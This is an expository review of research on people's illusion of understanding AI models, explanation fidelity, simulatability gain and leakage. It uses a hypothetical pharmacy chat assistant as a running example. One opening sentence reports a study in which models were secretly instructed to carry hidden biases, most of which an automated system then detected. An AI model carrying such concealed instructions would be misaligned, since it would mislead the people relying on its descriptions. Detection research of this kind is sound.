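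The survey that Lakkaraju and Bastani used to design misleading rules suggests that testers could ask likely readers which features they would object to, and test those first. Automated systems can suggest features that nobody mentioned. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features, their system detected 34 of the 40 planted biases.

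## Felt understanding and tested understanding

A manager at the pharmacy who has read "It declines questions about medicine doses" will probably feel that they know how the chat assistant behaves. But if they use that sentence to predict the assistant's responses to the 100 messages that mention a child, they will get only 40 right. They have an illusion of understanding, meaning that they believe they understand a model's behaviour when tests show that they can't predict it.

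Researchers need two measurements to detect the illusion. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand the model, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Tested understanding is how well they predict the model's outputs on new inputs. In many studies, researchers then ask people to rate themselves again. If the rating has fallen, the researchers conclude that people overrated themselves at the start.

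The illusion of understanding can occur even when the description is accurate. A manager who reads "It declines every message that mentions a child" may feel sure of the rule but not think to apply it to a message about "my 15-year-old" or a school first-aid kit. Checking the description against the model's behaviour wouldn't reveal this, because the mistake is in how the reader applies the description.

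### Zips and can openers

The method comes from Rozenblit and Keil's study of people's knowledge of everyday objects, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower than at the start. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

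*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts (such as the capital of Brazil), stories and procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work. The effect therefore isn't just general boastfulness.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for the illusion of understanding. One is that people who can name the main parts of something assume they know how the whole works. A pharmacy manager who hears that an AI assistant has a "safety filter" might assume this, even though the name doesn't specify which messages the filter stops. People also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. With complex subjects, they don't know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't tell how much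 their own leaves out. Finally, they seldom discover that they can't explain such things because they seldom have to try.

Other people's knowledge may add to the illusion. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that people have only skeletal ideas of how the world works and make up for it by relying on others who know more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. A manager with the assistant's documentation on file could feel informed for the same reason.

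These findings may not apply to behaviour descriptions. Rozenblit and Keil asked about mechanisms, and a behaviour description is about what a model does. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works. They usually want to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio waves work. Similarly, a customer can predict the pharmacy assistant perfectly without knowing anything about neural networks. If knowing what a model does is more like knowing a fact or a procedure, people might judge their own understanding quite accurately. Only experiments with models can settle whether they do.

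### The loan-risk experiment

Chromik and colleagues adapted the method to an AI model in 2021. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website, where an AI model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The researchers trained it on a public dataset of 614 loan requests, using seven features that included credit history, gender and number of dependants. Its predictions were correct for 83% of the requests they held back for testing.

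Participants saw 16 requests at a time in a kind of spreadsheet. Each prediction came with an explanation based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it:

predicted risk = 32% + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₇

The 32% is the share of requests in the dataset that ended in default. Each φ is the number of percentage points that one feature adds to or subtracts from this borrower's predicted risk, averaged over the ways of combining it with the other features. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 points. The spreadsheet coloured cells red for features that raised the predicted risk and blue for features that lowered it.

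These explanations are exact for a single prediction, but they can mislead anyone who generalises from them. Suppose a model gives every borrower a risk of 30%, except self-employed borrowers in rural areas, who get 50%. If very few borrowers are either self-employed or rural, the Shapley values for a borrower who is both will be about +10 percentage points for self-employment and +10 for the rural address. A reader who sees these values will expect a self-employed borrower in a city to get 40%, but the model gives 30%.

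The researchers ran the study twice. They recruited 40 people through a university mailing list, and a moderator supervised each one by video call. Another 107 people took part unsupervised through a website that pays people for small online tasks. This second group first spent up to five minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, during which they could load new requests or enter made-up ones to see what the model predicted. They then wrote 50 to 100 words describing the model's behaviour, took a test and saw their results.

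After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers had defined three of the levels for them. Level 1 meant being able to name the features and what the model predicts, level 4 meant knowing which features matter more than others, and level 7 meant knowing the effect of each feature value and how the values interact.

| Average rating after | Moderated (40 people) | Crowd workers (107 people) |
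|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing a description | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 25 of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 crowd workers rated themselves at least one level lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The crowd workers ended up rating themselves lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

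The two groups lost confidence at different points. Writing a description lowered the ratings of 19 of the 40 moderated participants but only 27 of the 107 crowd workers, whose average rating barely changed. The moderated group spent longer writing (10.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.7) and more than twice as long exploring the explanations. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to yourself corrects overconfidence only if you put in the effort. Taking the test didn't significantly lower ratings in either group. Most of the crowd workers don't seem to have realised how badly they had done until they saw the answers.

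The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five 20-point bands the model's prediction would fall into, and two asked which of three borrowers would get the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would average just under 1.9 correct answers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the crowd workers 2.66, about 16% and 13% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Many of the wrong answers were close, however. The moderated group was out by an average of 1.07 bands and the crowd workers by 1.22, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

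Participants clearly learned something about the model, but not enough to predict it reliably. It is harder to tell how much they overrated their understanding, because the study has no way to convert a rating out of 7 into an expected score out of 8. The average rating of 4.6 means little more than "I know which features matter more than others", and someone could know that and still put many borrowers in the wrong band.

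The study also can't show whether the explanations helped, because nobody took the test without seeing them first. The crowd workers' average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 after they saw the explanations, but some of that rise may have come from the extra time with the model.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest where the mistakes came from. One soon decided that credit history alone determined the prediction, then found an exception after loading more requests. Some remembered striking fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that a feature's effect always runs in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Some wrote their descriptions partly from their memory of the colours, so forgetting may explain some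 of the errors.

### Specialists and quality ratings

Chromik and colleagues studied people who mostly had no practical experience of AI, and they warn that professionals may reason differently. But expertise doesn't seem to protect people fully. Chromik and colleagues summarise a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020), *Interpreting Interpretability*, in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers used tools that display a model's behaviour visually. They took the displays at face value and didn't use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The displays seemed to encourage quick judgements where careful analysis was needed. Chromik and colleagues also mention a study of explanations for fraud detection, in which users didn't question the explanations even when the researchers prompted them to.

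People who can't tell how well they understand a model may also misjudge how much an explanation helps them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict the outputs of text and tabular classifiers with and without explanations, and compared five kinds of explanation. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME, which gives each feature a weight for a single prediction, helped people predict the outputs of tabular models. A method that uses prototypes helped them predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones had helped.

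This result is more useful than a fall in self-ratings because it compares what people felt with what they gained. A company that chose explanations by asking users which they liked would have been unlikely to find the ones that worked.

Recent studies of language models more often measure either felt or tested understanding than both. Palod and colleagues, for example, asked readers whether arguments for a model's exam answers had helped them understand how it reached those answers, which measures felt understanding. The readers also judged whether the answers were right, but that is a different skill from predicting what the model will answer next.

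### Generalising from one answer to another

Many people who use a language model have never read a description of it. They ask it a few questions and judge from the answers what it is good at. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these judgments and whether the models perform as expected.

Each person in the survey estimated the probability that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks in two sets of tests. One set covered academic and professional subjects, and the other contained tasks that had been difficult for language models.

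For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected of the answer to the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple formula based only on whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly consistent ways. Wrong answers also affect them more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

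People's expectations of a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a puzzle about where Claire ends up after players on a football team swap positions several times. People who saw its answer became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle about Alice, but it got that one wrong. In another case, the model correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending but failed at basic arithmetic.

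These mistakes matter because people decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is question x's share of all the questions people choose to ask model f, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same mix of questions, but in use the mix depends on what people believe about each model.

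A better model can have a lower success rate if users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users realise that the first can do only arithmetic, so they give it only arithmetic questions and it answers them all correctly. They see the second solve some hard problems and assume it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. Because the second model can do everything the first can and more, its users are worse off only if the wrong answers do enough harm to outweigh the extra right ones.

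To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues tested eight models on 500 pairs of questions. They compared the models' answers with BERT's predictions of what people would expect, not with people's actual responses. If someone gives a model a probability b of being right, the question scores b if the model is right and α(1 − b) if it is wrong. The researchers divide the total by the highest possible total, so the final score is between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

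| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst. At 99%, the order reversed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models, and that these models can therefore do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

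The evidence for the reversal is thin. GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold, and at 99% the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013. With 500 pairs, that difference could easily be chance, especially since the 99% score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and a good model gets fewer wrong. The score is therefore close to the average of 1 − b on those questions. All eight models scored about 0.38, which means people would have given each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong.

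All eight models are several years old, and newer ones make different mistakes. People in the survey also saw only one answer before they revised their estimates. More experience with a model might make people more accurate, or just more confident.

### Ordinary recalibration and hard tests

A sceptic could accept the loan study's results and still doubt that they show an illusion of understanding. People might lower any rating when asked for it a second time. Writing an explanation might change what they take "understanding" to mean. Or the test might just have been hard, and it would then be sensible for people to lower their ratings after seeing a poor result.

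*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested the first two possibilities with everyday objects and other familiar topics. Participants rated their understanding of six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. A control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. Before each rating, the researchers told everyone that "understanding" meant being able to say how each step causes the next, so that the word would mean the same thing both times.

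| | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six mechanical devices** | | | |
| The item they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| The items they didn't explain | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Control group | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| **Devices, nature and politics** | | | |
| The item they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| The items they didn't explain | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Control group | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

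The sceptic is partly right. In the experiment with devices, people who explained nothing lowered their ratings about half as much as people who explained something. Without a control group, researchers could mistake that part of the drop for an illusion. But explaining lowered ratings further, so rating a second time doesn't account for the whole drop. Meyers and colleagues also note that earlier studies usually found no drop after other control tasks.

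Their other result is more awkward for the usual interpretation. Researchers had assumed that people who try to explain a zip discover gaps in their knowledge of zips. But people who tried to explain a zip also became less sure that they understood speedometers or how snow forms. A failed explanation may simply make people more modest in general. If so, a loan officer who lowers their rating after trying to describe a model hasn't necessarily found anything wrong with their idea of that model. (More people seem to have dropped out of the explanation groups than the control groups, which could have left a more reflective set of people. The effect was smaller in the experiment with more dropouts, however, which counts against this.)

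Chromik and colleagues had no control group, but repeated rating is unlikely to explain their main result. The crowd workers rated their own understanding three times between exploring the explanations and finishing the test, and their average rating hardly changed. It then fell by a full point when they saw their low scores, which must have caused most of the fall.

The remaining possibility is that the test was too hard. Both questions that compared three borrowers used features with only medium or low average effects, so someone who had correctly learned the most important features might still have got them wrong. A low score on details that nobody needs to predict doesn't show that people misunderstood what matters.

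Critics sometimes raise regression to the mean as a further objection. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that it accounts for some of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill overestimate their abilities, though researchers disagree about how much. Regression could exaggerate how much the lowest scorers overrate themselves compared with others, because some of them will have scored low through bad luck, but it can't explain why a whole group's average rating falls, since nobody chose the group for its high ratings.

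A better design would avoid second ratings altogether. Before the test, each person says how many questions they expect to get right, and the researcher compares this with their actual score:

overconfidence = expected share correct − actual share correct

Both numbers are on the same scale, so researchers can compare them directly without deciding what score a rating of 4.6 should predict. Randomly assigning people to read different descriptions then shows whether a description improves their predictions or only raises their confidence.

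The pharmacy could do this by testing three groups of managers on 20 messages, half of which the assistant declined. These results are invented, but each description would produce roughly these scores.

| What the managers read | Expected correct answers | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 10 |
| "It declines questions about medicine doses" | 18 | 14 |
| "It declines every message that mentions a child" | 17 | 20 |

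The analyst's sentence helps the managers get four more answers right, but it raises the number they expect to get right by seven, so they are more overconfident than the managers who read nothing. The group with the correct rule shows that the test isn't too hard, because anyone who knows how the assistant behaves can get full marks.

The managers would also need to know how the researcher had chosen the messages. The analyst's sentence is right about 90% of the pharmacy's ordinary messages, or 18 out of 20. A manager who expected it to be right about 18 messages in the test might therefore have judged its everyday accuracy correctly, and been wrong only because the test contained five times as many refusals as usual.

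## When a simplified description still gives understanding

In the invented test of 20 messages, managers who had read the analyst's sentence about doses were overconfident, but they also got four more answers right than managers who had read nothing. It would be odd to call everything they learned an illusion. The case for calling it one is a short argument:

1. To understand a model's behaviour is, at least in part, to be able to predict it in the cases that matter.
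2. This description doesn't improve people's predictions in those cases.
3. So the understanding that people feel when they read it is illusory.

The conclusion follows as long as the readers couldn't already predict the model's behaviour. Fidelity isn't a premise of the argument. Low fidelity is only evidence, and sometimes weak evidence, that a description doesn't improve predictions, because a description that is wrong about many inputs may still help with the ones a reader cares about.

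### Understanding and prediction

One objection is that people can understand something by grasping a pattern or a cause, even if they can't predict it accurately. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) gives the example of vampire bats, which must feed every night and which regurgitate blood for bats that have failed to find any. Biologists model this sharing as a game that two bats play repeatedly, in which a bat benefits in the long run from returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction. Nobody could use it to predict whether a particular bat will share its food tonight, but it helps to explain how sharing could have evolved. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) summarises a related view held by the philosopher Michael Friedman, that science increases understanding by reducing the number of phenomena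 people have to treat as independent.

This kind of understanding still involves prediction. On Fleisher's account, people who grasp an explanation can use its information about causes. Someone who grasps the bat model should expect sharing to be rarer in a species whose members seldom meet twice. The predictions that matter may therefore be general ones rather than forecasts of single events, which the argument allows. The objection also has less force against behaviour descriptions than against scientific theories, because people read a behaviour description to find out what a model does. An engineer who knows that the pharmacy assistant has a keyword filter, but doesn't know the keywords, understands something about the cause of its refusals but very little about its behaviour.

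Accurate prediction without understanding is easier to find. A list of the pharmacy's 1,000 messages and the assistant's responses predicts every response, yet someone could memorise it without noticing that the refused messages all mention a child. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn of a similar problem when scientists use AI to study the world. In what they call the "prediction–explanation fallacy", scientists treat a model built for prediction as an explanation, although even the most accurate model may have little to do with the process that produced the data. One of their illustrations shows a scientist who has a model that is 97% accurate and overestimates how deeply they understand the phenomenon. They note that the tension between prediction and explanation is much older than recent AI.

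Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that more accurate models and explanations would still not show how a natural phenomenon works. Suppose a model predicts a phenomenon perfectly, and an explanation reports exactly how the model does it. Scientists can check the predictions only against the phenomenon's outcomes and the explanation only against the model, so neither check shows whether the phenomenon works in the same way as the model. The explanation can still suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test by other means.

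Understanding may still require prediction, but these cases show that it requires something else as well. Success on a prediction test therefore doesn't prove understanding. The sentence about the family-health page also predicted all 1,000 responses, but it was wrong about what the assistant responded to.

### The ideal gas law

Fleisher mainly questions a different step, the inference that an inaccurate explanation gives no real understanding. Critics object that a simplified copy of a model works differently from the original and sometimes predicts different outputs, so it offers only what Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that simplified copies have both faults but denies that they rule out understanding, because successful scientific models have them too. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood in such a model an idealisation.

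A standard example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P of a gas to its volume V, its amount n and its temperature T, with R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. Both assumptions are false, and the van der Waals equation corrects for them:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constants a and b are ones that chemists measure for each gas. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide (one mole) in 25 litres at 27°C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation does. In half a litre, the difference is about 25%.

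People who use the ideal gas law know that it becomes less accurate as a gas gets denser, so they can tell whether the error matters to them. An error of 0.4% doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how much a balloon will expand as it rises. The law's false assumptions are also informative. It assumes that molecules don't attract each other, and because it still works well at low pressure, attraction must make little difference there.

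Fleisher argues that LIME, the feature-weighting method, has the same advantages. It is simple enough to follow, it identifies features that make little difference by setting their influence to zero, and it focuses on the pattern people want to know about, such as how a small change to a loan application would affect the decision. In one example from its developers, LIME showed that an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, a problem people can recognise without an exact copy of the classifier.

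Fleisher concedes that simplicity alone is not enough, because anyone can write a simple model that is false. A good idealisation must also predict well. Sullivan (2024) proposes *SIDEs*, a framework for telling good idealisations from deceptive explanations, and objects that Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME aim to be good idealisations, not that they succeed. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method matched the black box at most about 85% of the time.

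Sullivan contrasts the gas law, whose false assumptions hardly affect the result at low pressure, with the Dutch health institute RIVM's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This distorted a comparison that affected real people, putting too much of the blame on farms. Later versions left the shortcut out.

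### Rudin's argument against approximate explanations

Rudin argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and people who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust the explanation or the model. Rudin is mainly concerned with finding faults in models and with high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail. For these decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. One such model predicts rearrest with three rules about age and past crimes, and Rudin reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS.

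Fleisher agrees with Rudin that a perfect explanation would make the model unnecessary, and adds that for many neural networks no simple explanation could be that accurate. Rudin's point applies to descriptions that cover everything a model outputs, as a perfect description of a bail classifier would. But a description can be perfectly accurate about one part of a model's behaviour without replacing the model. For example, "It declines every message that mentions a child" is always right about when the assistant declines, and the pharmacy still needs the assistant to answer customers.

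The point about 90% agreement is harder to answer, because a defendant gains nothing from an explanation that is right on average if their own case might be one of the exceptions. The gas law avoids this difficulty because its users know where it fails. If a description's errors all fall among inputs that readers can recognise, readers can check those inputs separately and trust the description elsewhere. A single fidelity figure doesn't identify those inputs, so anyone who defends a description as an idealisation has to show where its errors are.

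The errors in a simplified description are harder to work out for AI models than for gases. Physicists can use a theory of molecules to derive corrections to the gas law as precisely as they like, so they can work out its errors in advance. Nobody has such a theory for a chat model, so people can find a description's errors only by testing it, and only for the inputs they try. Fleisher replies that scientists are in much the same position with evolution and climate, which they can study only through imperfect models, and that they judge those models partly by how well they predict. This is a fair defence of approximate explanations in general, but it means the case for any particular one depends on its test results. Fleisher accepts that successful uses may be rare at present.

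### Two descriptions of the pharmacy assistant

A better description than the analyst's might be "It declines most messages about children." Suppose 90 of the 100 messages that mention a child are about the child, and the other 10 mention a child only in passing, such as "My toddler broke my reading glasses. Do you sell any?" The assistant declines all 100. A reader of the better description would expect the assistant to decline the 90 and answer everything else.

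The table shows how many messages each description predicts correctly. It includes "It never declines" as a guess managers might make if they had read nothing.

| Messages the reader cares about | "It never declines" | "It declines questions about medicine doses" | "It declines most messages about children" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 messages | 900 | 900 | 990 |
| The 80 questions about doses | 40 | 40 | 80 |
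| The 100 messages that mention a child | 0 | 40 | 90 |

Some managers want to know which dosing advice a pharmacist should check, so they care about the 80 dose questions. The analyst's sentence predicts no more of these answers correctly than the guess does, and its mistakes are more dangerous because it leads managers to expect refusals where the assistant gives adults advice. For this purpose, the argument succeeds and the managers' feeling of understanding is an illusion. The sentence is still informative for managers who want to know how the assistant treats parents, because it predicts 40 of the 100 refusals, when they might otherwise have expected none.

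Sullivan suggests a test that helps to explain the difference between the two descriptions. If a description treats some features as irrelevant, removing them from an input shouldn't change the model's output:

b(X − Y) = b(X)

Here b is the black-box model, X is the set of features in the input, and Y is any group of features that are irrelevant according to the description. According to the analyst's sentence, children are irrelevant. But if a customer changes "How much ibuprofen can I give my child?" to "How much ibuprofen can I take?", the assistant answers instead of declining, so the sentence leaves out the only feature that matters. The better description fails the test only on the 10 messages that mention a child in passing.

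The word "most" in the simplified description doesn't help readers find the cases where the description fails. It wrongly implies that the assistant answers some messages about children, and it doesn't indicate that the assistant declines messages about other things. "It declines every message that mentions a child" is almost as short and has no errors, so anyone who knows the exact rule should use it. A simplification is useful when the exact rule is unknown or too long to use, which is probably the usual situation with chat models.

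### Purpose, scope and errors

A simplified description is legitimate if its writer states its purpose and which inputs it covers, and knows where and how often it is wrong. The table shows why the purpose matters, since the same sentence helps somewhat in predicting how the assistant treats parents but doesn't help in deciding which advice to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes purpose part of its definition of an explanation, which is a simpler model for answering a chosen set of questions, together with a measure of how wrong its answers are.

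A description's scope matters because a simplification that is harmless for some inputs may be seriously wrong for others, as the ideal gas law is at high pressure. Where the errors occur matters as well as how many there are. Ten errors in 1,000 messages would be a minor problem if they all concerned opening hours, but not if they all concerned overdoses.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose a stricter standard. They draw on constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a theory must fit everything people have observed but doesn't have to be true of what they can't observe. Under this standard, a simplified copy of a model must match every recorded output, and its maintainers must revise the copy whenever a new output contradicts it. The maintainers must also document their assumptions and revisions, and they make no claim about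 the model's real reasoning.

Matching past records is not enough, because the analyst's sentence matched every refusal the analyst had seen and was still inaccurate. The commitment to revise is more valuable, because the analyst would have had to change the sentence as soon as one adult got an answer about a dose. The standard is less suited to chat models. Müller and colleagues assume that the model's behaviour is fixed, but chat models' responses are partly random, so a stated error rate is more realistic for them than a rule against errors.

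Readers also need to know where a simplified description is wrong. Sullivan points out that the gas law works as an idealisation partly because its users know enough physics to see where it is false. Most readers of a description of an AI model lack comparable knowledge, so the description has to state its limits. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would at least discourage people from reading them as accounts of how a model works.

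If the pharmacy didn't yet know the exact rule, it could write:

> This description is for deciding which replies a pharmacist should check. The assistant declines messages about children and answers other messages, including adults' questions about doses. We tested the description on 1,000 messages from our website, and it was wrong about 10. The assistant declined these 10 messages, which mentioned a child only in passing.

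A manager who read this would know to have a pharmacist check the advice to adults. They would also know that nobody had tested the description on messages from other sources, such as the pharmacy's phone line.

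## Baselines that separate a description's content from what its reader already assumed

Someone who has never read a description of the pharmacy assistant can predict most of what it does. They know pharmacies want to answer questions about opening hours, and may guess that a cautious pharmacy leaves children's doses to a pharmacist. If they predict refusals for the 40 questions about a child's dose and answers for everything else, they will be right about 940 of the 1,000 messages. The predictions a simulator would make without a description are called the simulator prior, and this reader's prior is 94% accurate.

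Now suppose the same reader gets the analyst's sentence, "It declines questions about medicine doses", and follows it. Their predictions change only for the 40 adults who ask about their own dose. The reader had correctly expected the model to answer these adults and now wrongly expects it to refuse, so their accuracy falls to 90%. The sentence has a fidelity of 90%, but this reader would have done better without it.

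### Gain over the simulator prior

Simulatability gain is the simulator's accuracy with the description minus its accuracy without it. For this reader it is 90 − 94 = −4 percentage points. A gain of a few points is modest if the simulator was wrong half the time and impressive if it was nearly always right. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

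The analyst's sentence gets (0.90 − 0.94) ÷ (1 − 0.94), or −0.67.

| What the reader gets | Accuracy | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | | |
| "It declines questions about medicine doses" | 90% | −4 points | −0.67 |
| "It declines most messages about children" | 99% | +5 points | 0.83 |
| "It declines every message that mentions a child" | 100% | +6 points | 1 |

Counting mistakes gives the same result. Without a description, the reader makes 60 mistakes. The second description in the table removes 50 of them and adds none, while the analyst's sentence removes none and adds 40.

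No description can score above 1 on the normalised scale, but one that made this reader wrong about every message would score −15.7, so a few bad descriptions can dominate an average. Mayne and colleagues also note that the measure becomes noisy when the simulator is already nearly perfect. In a test of 100 messages, this reader would make about six mistakes, so a single message could move the normalised gain by 0.17. Testers should publish both accuracies alongside the normalised gain.

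The gain also depends on what the reader already expects. The managers in the earlier invented test of 20 messages expected no refusals, so the analyst's sentence helped them. A reader who already expects refusals about children's doses learns nothing true from it. A gain reported without saying who the simulator was and what they already knew is therefore as hard to interpret as a fidelity figure reported without the frequency of refusals.

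### Choosing what to compare with

If a simulator predicts better with a description than with none, the gain could have several explanations. Reading any text about a chatbot might have improved its guesses, or the description might contain general facts about pharmacies that would fit many other assistants. Each of the following controls tests a different explanation.

| What the reader gets instead | Pharmacy version | What the comparison isolates |
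|---|---|---|
| No description | The messages alone | What the reader already assumed |
| A random or shuffled description | A sentence about a bank's assistant | The effect of having some description to read |
| Another model's description | A sentence about a rival pharmacy's assistant | What is common to assistants of this kind |
| A few raw examples | The refusals that the analyst looked at | What the sentence adds to the records behind it |
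| A description that only gives away the answer | An example follows below | How much the test rewards leaks |

A description that does no better than raw examples may still be worth having, because people can read one sentence faster than 20 conversations. That time saving doesn't justify a description that does no better than a random one.

Huang and colleagues paired GPT-4's descriptions with neurons they weren't written for, as a random control, and then did the same with groups of neurons. For each group, they trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the group's activations) to pick out inputs that fit the description.

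| Neurons in the group | F1, neurons with matching descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The descriptions' advantage over random neurons shrinks from 0.56 to 0.04 as the groups get larger, though someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the descriptions fit larger groups better. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger groups already included most of the relevant neurons. It also seems likely that a trained probe can find many categories in almost any 16 neurons, in which case the 0.73 reflects the probe more than the descriptions.

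### Another model's explanation

Substituting another model's description is a stricter control, because the substitute is on the right subject. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied this control to explanations of single answers. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly, in percentage points.

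| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

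Step-by-step reasoning looks like by far the best guide to how a model behaves largely because it contains information about the passage and the questions, which would help predict any competent model. GPT-5 mini gained 24.0 points when it used Llama's reasoning to predict Llama's answers, and it still gained 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters as much, when it used the same reasoning to predict the other two models' answers. In one case, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. Anyone who reads that can predict that a careful model won't give a founding date for the Eastern office.

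That leaves about six points that might reflect information specific to Llama. The figure is rough because the three models weren't equally easy to predict. Mayne and colleagues also compared models' own explanations with explanations from other models, and found that the models' own had an advantage. The next section covers that result.

Readability doesn't guarantee that a description is useful. The fluent rewriting came from the same attribution method as the templates and read more naturally, but it helped the simulator far less than the bare sentence from the passage did. This may be because GPT-4o-mini had to fit the evidence into one concise sentence and lost details the simulator needed.

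### Explanations that give away the answer

A simulator can also succeed because the explanation contains the output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In their example, a model had to choose what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to. It chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A simulator can get the model's answer from this explanation without looking at the question.

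Leakage isn't a fault in itself. By one estimate, about 85% of human-written explanations leaked the answer on one set of questions and 97% on another. The problem is that a high score may come entirely from leaks.

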